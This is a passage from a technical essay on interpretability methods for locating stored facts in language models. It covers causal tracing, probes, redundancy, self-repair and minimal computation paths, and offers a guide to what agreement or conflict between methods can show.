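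*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives a practical way to check for shared errors. Campbell and Fiske argue that measures of a trait need both convergent validity, meaning that different methods agree about the trait, and discriminant validity, meaning that the measures differ from measures of other things. A test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other things. In a 1936 study of a social intelligence test, three of its parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used different kinds of task, so the test gave no sign of measuring a separate ability.

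With facts in place of traits and localization maps in place of test scores, their four requirements are:

1. Two methods should give clearly similar maps for the same fact.
2. Those maps should be more alike than the maps that the two methods give for different facts.
3. They should also be more alike than the maps that one method gives for different facts.
4. The methods should agree about which facts have similar maps and which don't.

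These invented rank correlations show how a result can look good by the first requirement and poor by the others. The values in brackets are for repeated runs of one method on one fact:

| | Tracing, Space Needle | Tracing, Tim Duncan | Probe, Space Needle | Probe, Tim Duncan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing, Space Needle | (0.88) | | | |
| Tracing, Tim Duncan | 0.80 | (0.86) | | |
| Probe, Space Needle | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.90) | |
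| Probe, Tim Duncan | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.78 | (0.89) |

Tracing and probing correlate at 0.55 and 0.56 for the same fact and at about 0.50 for different facts, so only about 0.05 of the agreement is specific to the fact. Each method's maps of the two facts correlate much more strongly, at 0.80 and 0.78, so a map mainly reflects the method that produced it. Campbell and Fiske found this pattern throughout the psychological tests of their time. In one study, pupils' ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at 0.13. Campbell and Fiske suggest that we can usually hope for, at most, some agreement specific to the trait beyond what the methods share.

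Causal tracing maps need to differ between facts only when they are used as evidence for claims about individual facts. For the general claim that early-to-middle MLPs store facts, the peak should vanish, or at least shrink a lot, when the model has no memorized fact to recall, as with invented or very obscure subjects.

There is some evidence that causal tracing gives a result specific to memorized facts, since Saynova and colleagues found its usual MLP peak only for those. The search for knowledge neurons, by contrast, leads to the top layers of BERT for both facts and grammar. A probe trained on towers the model knows should predict the cities of towers the model has never encountered no better than their names alone allow. Any agreement between two methods should also weaken for these unfamiliar towers.

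Several things could make two methods agree on a region that doesn't store the fact:

- Attention may gather the subject's name at its last token, and everything that depends on the name then changes there. Single-token subjects reduce this problem, and facts planted in later layers would expose it.
- Damage to an early layer affects everything after it, so any removal method may give early layers a high score. The same removal on unrelated tasks would show how much of the effect is general.
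- Some neurons matter for almost every prompt, as *Darkness Visible* suggests. Maps for mismatched facts would reveal them.
- A name can hint at the answer, which would help both a probe and the model. Invented subjects with randomly assigned answers remove the hint.
- Researchers may look only in the MLPs because earlier work pointed there, so their methods never have the chance to find attention heads. The solution is to score both.

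### Where disagreement comes from

When two methods disagree, Wimsatt suggests asking whether they measured the same thing. If they did, the difference must come from how each method interacts with the model, and explaining it can improve both. Jacob Stegenga is less optimistic. In a chapter of *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), he argues that conflicting results are everywhere in science and that scientists have no systematic way to combine the evidence. Counting how many methods favour each layer is a bad way to combine it. If causal tracing, knockout and gradient attribution favour one layer and a probe favours another, the first three are not three independent results, because they share most of their assumptions.

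When methods disagree, it is often because they measure different things. For example, a probe may read "Seattle" in a layer-25 state that no component uses, while tracing gives that state a low score. The researcher can check this by changing only the directions that the probe reads, one layer at a time. If the change affects the answer in layer 10 but not in layer 25, both results were correct, because the layer-25 state contains the information but the model does not use it to answer.

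The methods may also locate a fact at different scales, such as a range of layers and a single neuron within it. To test whether the neuron accounts for what the wider region does, the researcher can disable the neuron and rerun the coarser method. If the region's score collapses, the neuron is the better localization. If the score barely changes, the neuron is at most a small part of the site.

Redundancy, meaning that the model has more than one way to get the answer, causes a more interesting conflict, because a method that removes components and one that restores them can give opposite results without either making a mistake. Let A and B be two MLPs that might supply "Seattle":

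| Arrangement | Answer after removing A alone | Answer after restoring A alone in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Only A supplies the fact | Lost | Recovered |
| A and B both supply it, and either is enough | Kept | Recovered |
| A and B each supply a necessary part | Lost | Not recovered |
| B takes over only when A fails | Kept | Recovered |

Suppose a model can recall a fact using either of two MLPs, A and B. Removing A alone would have little effect, so a researcher who only removes components would conclude that A doesn't matter. A researcher who only restores components would reach the same conclusion if the model needed both MLPs, because restoring A alone wouldn't be enough. This is a good reason to use both methods. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) do so in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, and point out that removal may simply disrupt the model and that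 restoration can change an output even when other components would have preserved it.

Their experiments concern attention heads, not stored facts. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of the letters B and C and measured how these counts shifted its preference between two answer words. Removing one head cut this effect by 91% when all the Bs came first, but removing twelve heads cut it by only 66% when the Cs came first. Even within one small model, the order of the input can evidently affect whether a mechanism looks compact or spread out.

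The last arrangement in the table is self-repair, in which a component takes over only when another one fails. Hochman and colleagues mention two precedents. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads that become active when the main ones are disrupted, and in 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect". Both studies mostly concern how information reaches the final token, so they are only indirect evidence about recall at the subject.

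Self-repair gives the same two results as simple redundancy. To tell them apart, a researcher can record B's output in an undisturbed run, hold it at that value, and then remove A. If the model still gives the answer, B was already supplying it in the normal run. If the answer disappears, B was not supplying it and would have had to change its output to take over.

### Minimal computation paths

Hochman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of redundancy in how a model processes a subject. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model gets right. For each prompt, they looked for a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough to keep the right answer but is no longer enough if any layer is removed.

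Their method has two operations. Locking freezes the subject's state from one layer onwards. Isolating tests a chosen set of layers:

1. Give the subject's original embeddings to the first layer in the set.
2. Give each further layer in the set the output of the one before it.
3. Give the skipped layers the states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel.
4. Check whether the model still completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

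Later tokens can also attend to the subject's tokens in the skipped layers, where those tokens now represent Bill Gates. If the answer is still "German", the original content of those layers wasn't necessary. The search starts at the embeddings and skips as many layers as possible at each step. In an example from Hochman and colleagues, the answer changes to "English" if the search jumps straight to layer 5, but stays "German" if it jumps to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

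The search for the primary path stopped at the earliest layer where locking preserved the answer. When the search continued to the end of the model, it found a different path for 80.1% of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen.

| | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average end layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average length, counting the embeddings as a step | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
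| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Answer lost when only the path's final state is available | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Paths in which a layer has to pass information to later tokens | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |

The primary paths end early, which fits the usual account of enrichment. They are not very sparse, especially in LLaMA, where they skip less than one layer on average. The alternative paths are longer and much deeper.

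The last two rows show that in many cases the later tokens need information from earlier in the path as well as from its end, which suggests that the state at the end often doesn't contain the complete fact. For about 15% of all paths, they need information from the first layer. This surprised Hochman and colleagues because the model shouldn't have computed the answer by then. Perhaps that layer passes on the subject's identity and the model retrieves the fact at the later tokens. The late route that Nief and colleagues found by grafting would allow this.

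Hochman and colleagues also joined the start of a primary path to the end of the alternative path for the same fact. At least one such combination worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, so different sequences of layers can sometimes perform the same function.

They conclude that models store facts redundantly across many layers. The experiment is better evidence for redundant computation than for redundant storage. A layer on a minimal path might retrieve the fact, but it might also combine the parts of the subject's name or convert an existing answer into a form that later layers can use. The model has to combine the tokens of a multi-token name wherever the fact is stored, so we would expect paths of several layers even if a single MLP stored the fact. A researcher could run the same search on facts planted in one known layer. If the paths were still about six steps long,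 path length would be weak evidence of how widely the model spreads a fact.

The 80.1% and 82.7% also include every alternative path that differs at all from the primary one, even if the two paths share layers. A shared layer could be the one that stores the fact. A count of facts that have two paths with no shared layers would be stronger evidence of duplicate storage. Even then, the final token might be retrieving the fact in both cases.

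This is itself a patching study, and the alternative paths end deeper when the skipped layers don't receive another subject's states. In LLaMA, the length of the paths hardly changed, at 8.99 steps, but layers 27 to 30 appeared in 9 to 15% of them, up from 1 to 3%. The number of steps therefore seems more reliable than the particular layers.

Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that their search takes the longest possible jump at each step and tries only two stopping points, so it probably misses other paths and underestimates the redundancy. They leave open whether the model uses the alternative paths in normal runs or whether these paths are leftovers from training. The control for self-repair could help with this question. A researcher could hold the deeper layers at the outputs they give in a normal run, block the primary path, and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

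### No single site, or a broad one

These results are consistent with two views of storage. The model may keep a fact in several places that can replace one another. Or it may keep the fact in one broad site, such as the early MLPs at the subject's last token, so that storage looks scattered only if one expects a single layer.

The broad-site view explains why the primary paths usually end in the first quarter of the model and why probes show most of their gains there. It also fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact, and Hase and colleagues' conjecture that many layers could. The main evidence against it is that the grafting experiments found retrieval at the final token, outside any such site, and that Elhelo and colleagues found format-specific components. The alternative paths would also be evidence against it if the model turned out to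 use them.

Facts from pretraining seem more likely to depend on a broad main site with some additional routes, but most of the evidence for this doesn't separate storage from preparation. The claim is also easy to satisfy, because a region that covers half the layers would contain a randomly chosen peak half the time. Agreement between methods on such a region therefore provides little support.

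The two views predict different results if a researcher removes the fact from the proposed region and then searches for minimal paths again. The removal would have to change only that region's weights and last through retraining on other facts. If the fact was stored only there, no path through the remaining layers should produce the answer. If a deeper path still works, at least part of the fact must be stored elsewhere.

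### From patterns of results to conclusions

The conclusions in this table assume the same model, facts, prompts and tokens for every method.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing, knockout and gradient attribution agree | The answer depends on what the site outputs | A method with a different score, such as a probe |
| Tracing and probe gains agree, equally well for memorized facts and guesses | The site helps to process subjects or prompts in general | Invented subjects and unrelated tasks |
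| Tracing and probe gains agree only for memorized facts, but equally well for matching and mismatched ones | The region is involved in recalling facts in general | More detailed maps of individual facts |
| Tracing and probe gains agree only for memorized facts, and better for matching than for mismatched ones | The site is a good candidate for storing the individual fact | Removal followed by relearning |
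| The probe finds the fact where tracing finds no effect | Someone can decode the fact there, but the model may not use it | Changing only the directions that the probe reads |
| Tracing finds an effect where the probe finds nothing | The site supplies something the answer needs, perhaps only the subject's identity | A more flexible probe, with planted facts as a control |
| Restoring a component recovers the answer, but removing it changes nothing | The model has another route or a backup | Removing the component while holding possible backups at their normal outputs |
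| Removing a component loses the answer, but restoring it alone recovers nothing | Several components are necessary, or the removal caused general damage | Restoring several components together |
| Removal at the site resists relearning, and equal removal elsewhere doesn't | The weights there probably supply the fact, at the grain of the region tested | Smaller regions, and other facts about the same subject |
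| Methods still conflict after allowing for question, grain and redundancy | At least one of them is misleading for this kind of fact | Both methods on facts planted in known layers |
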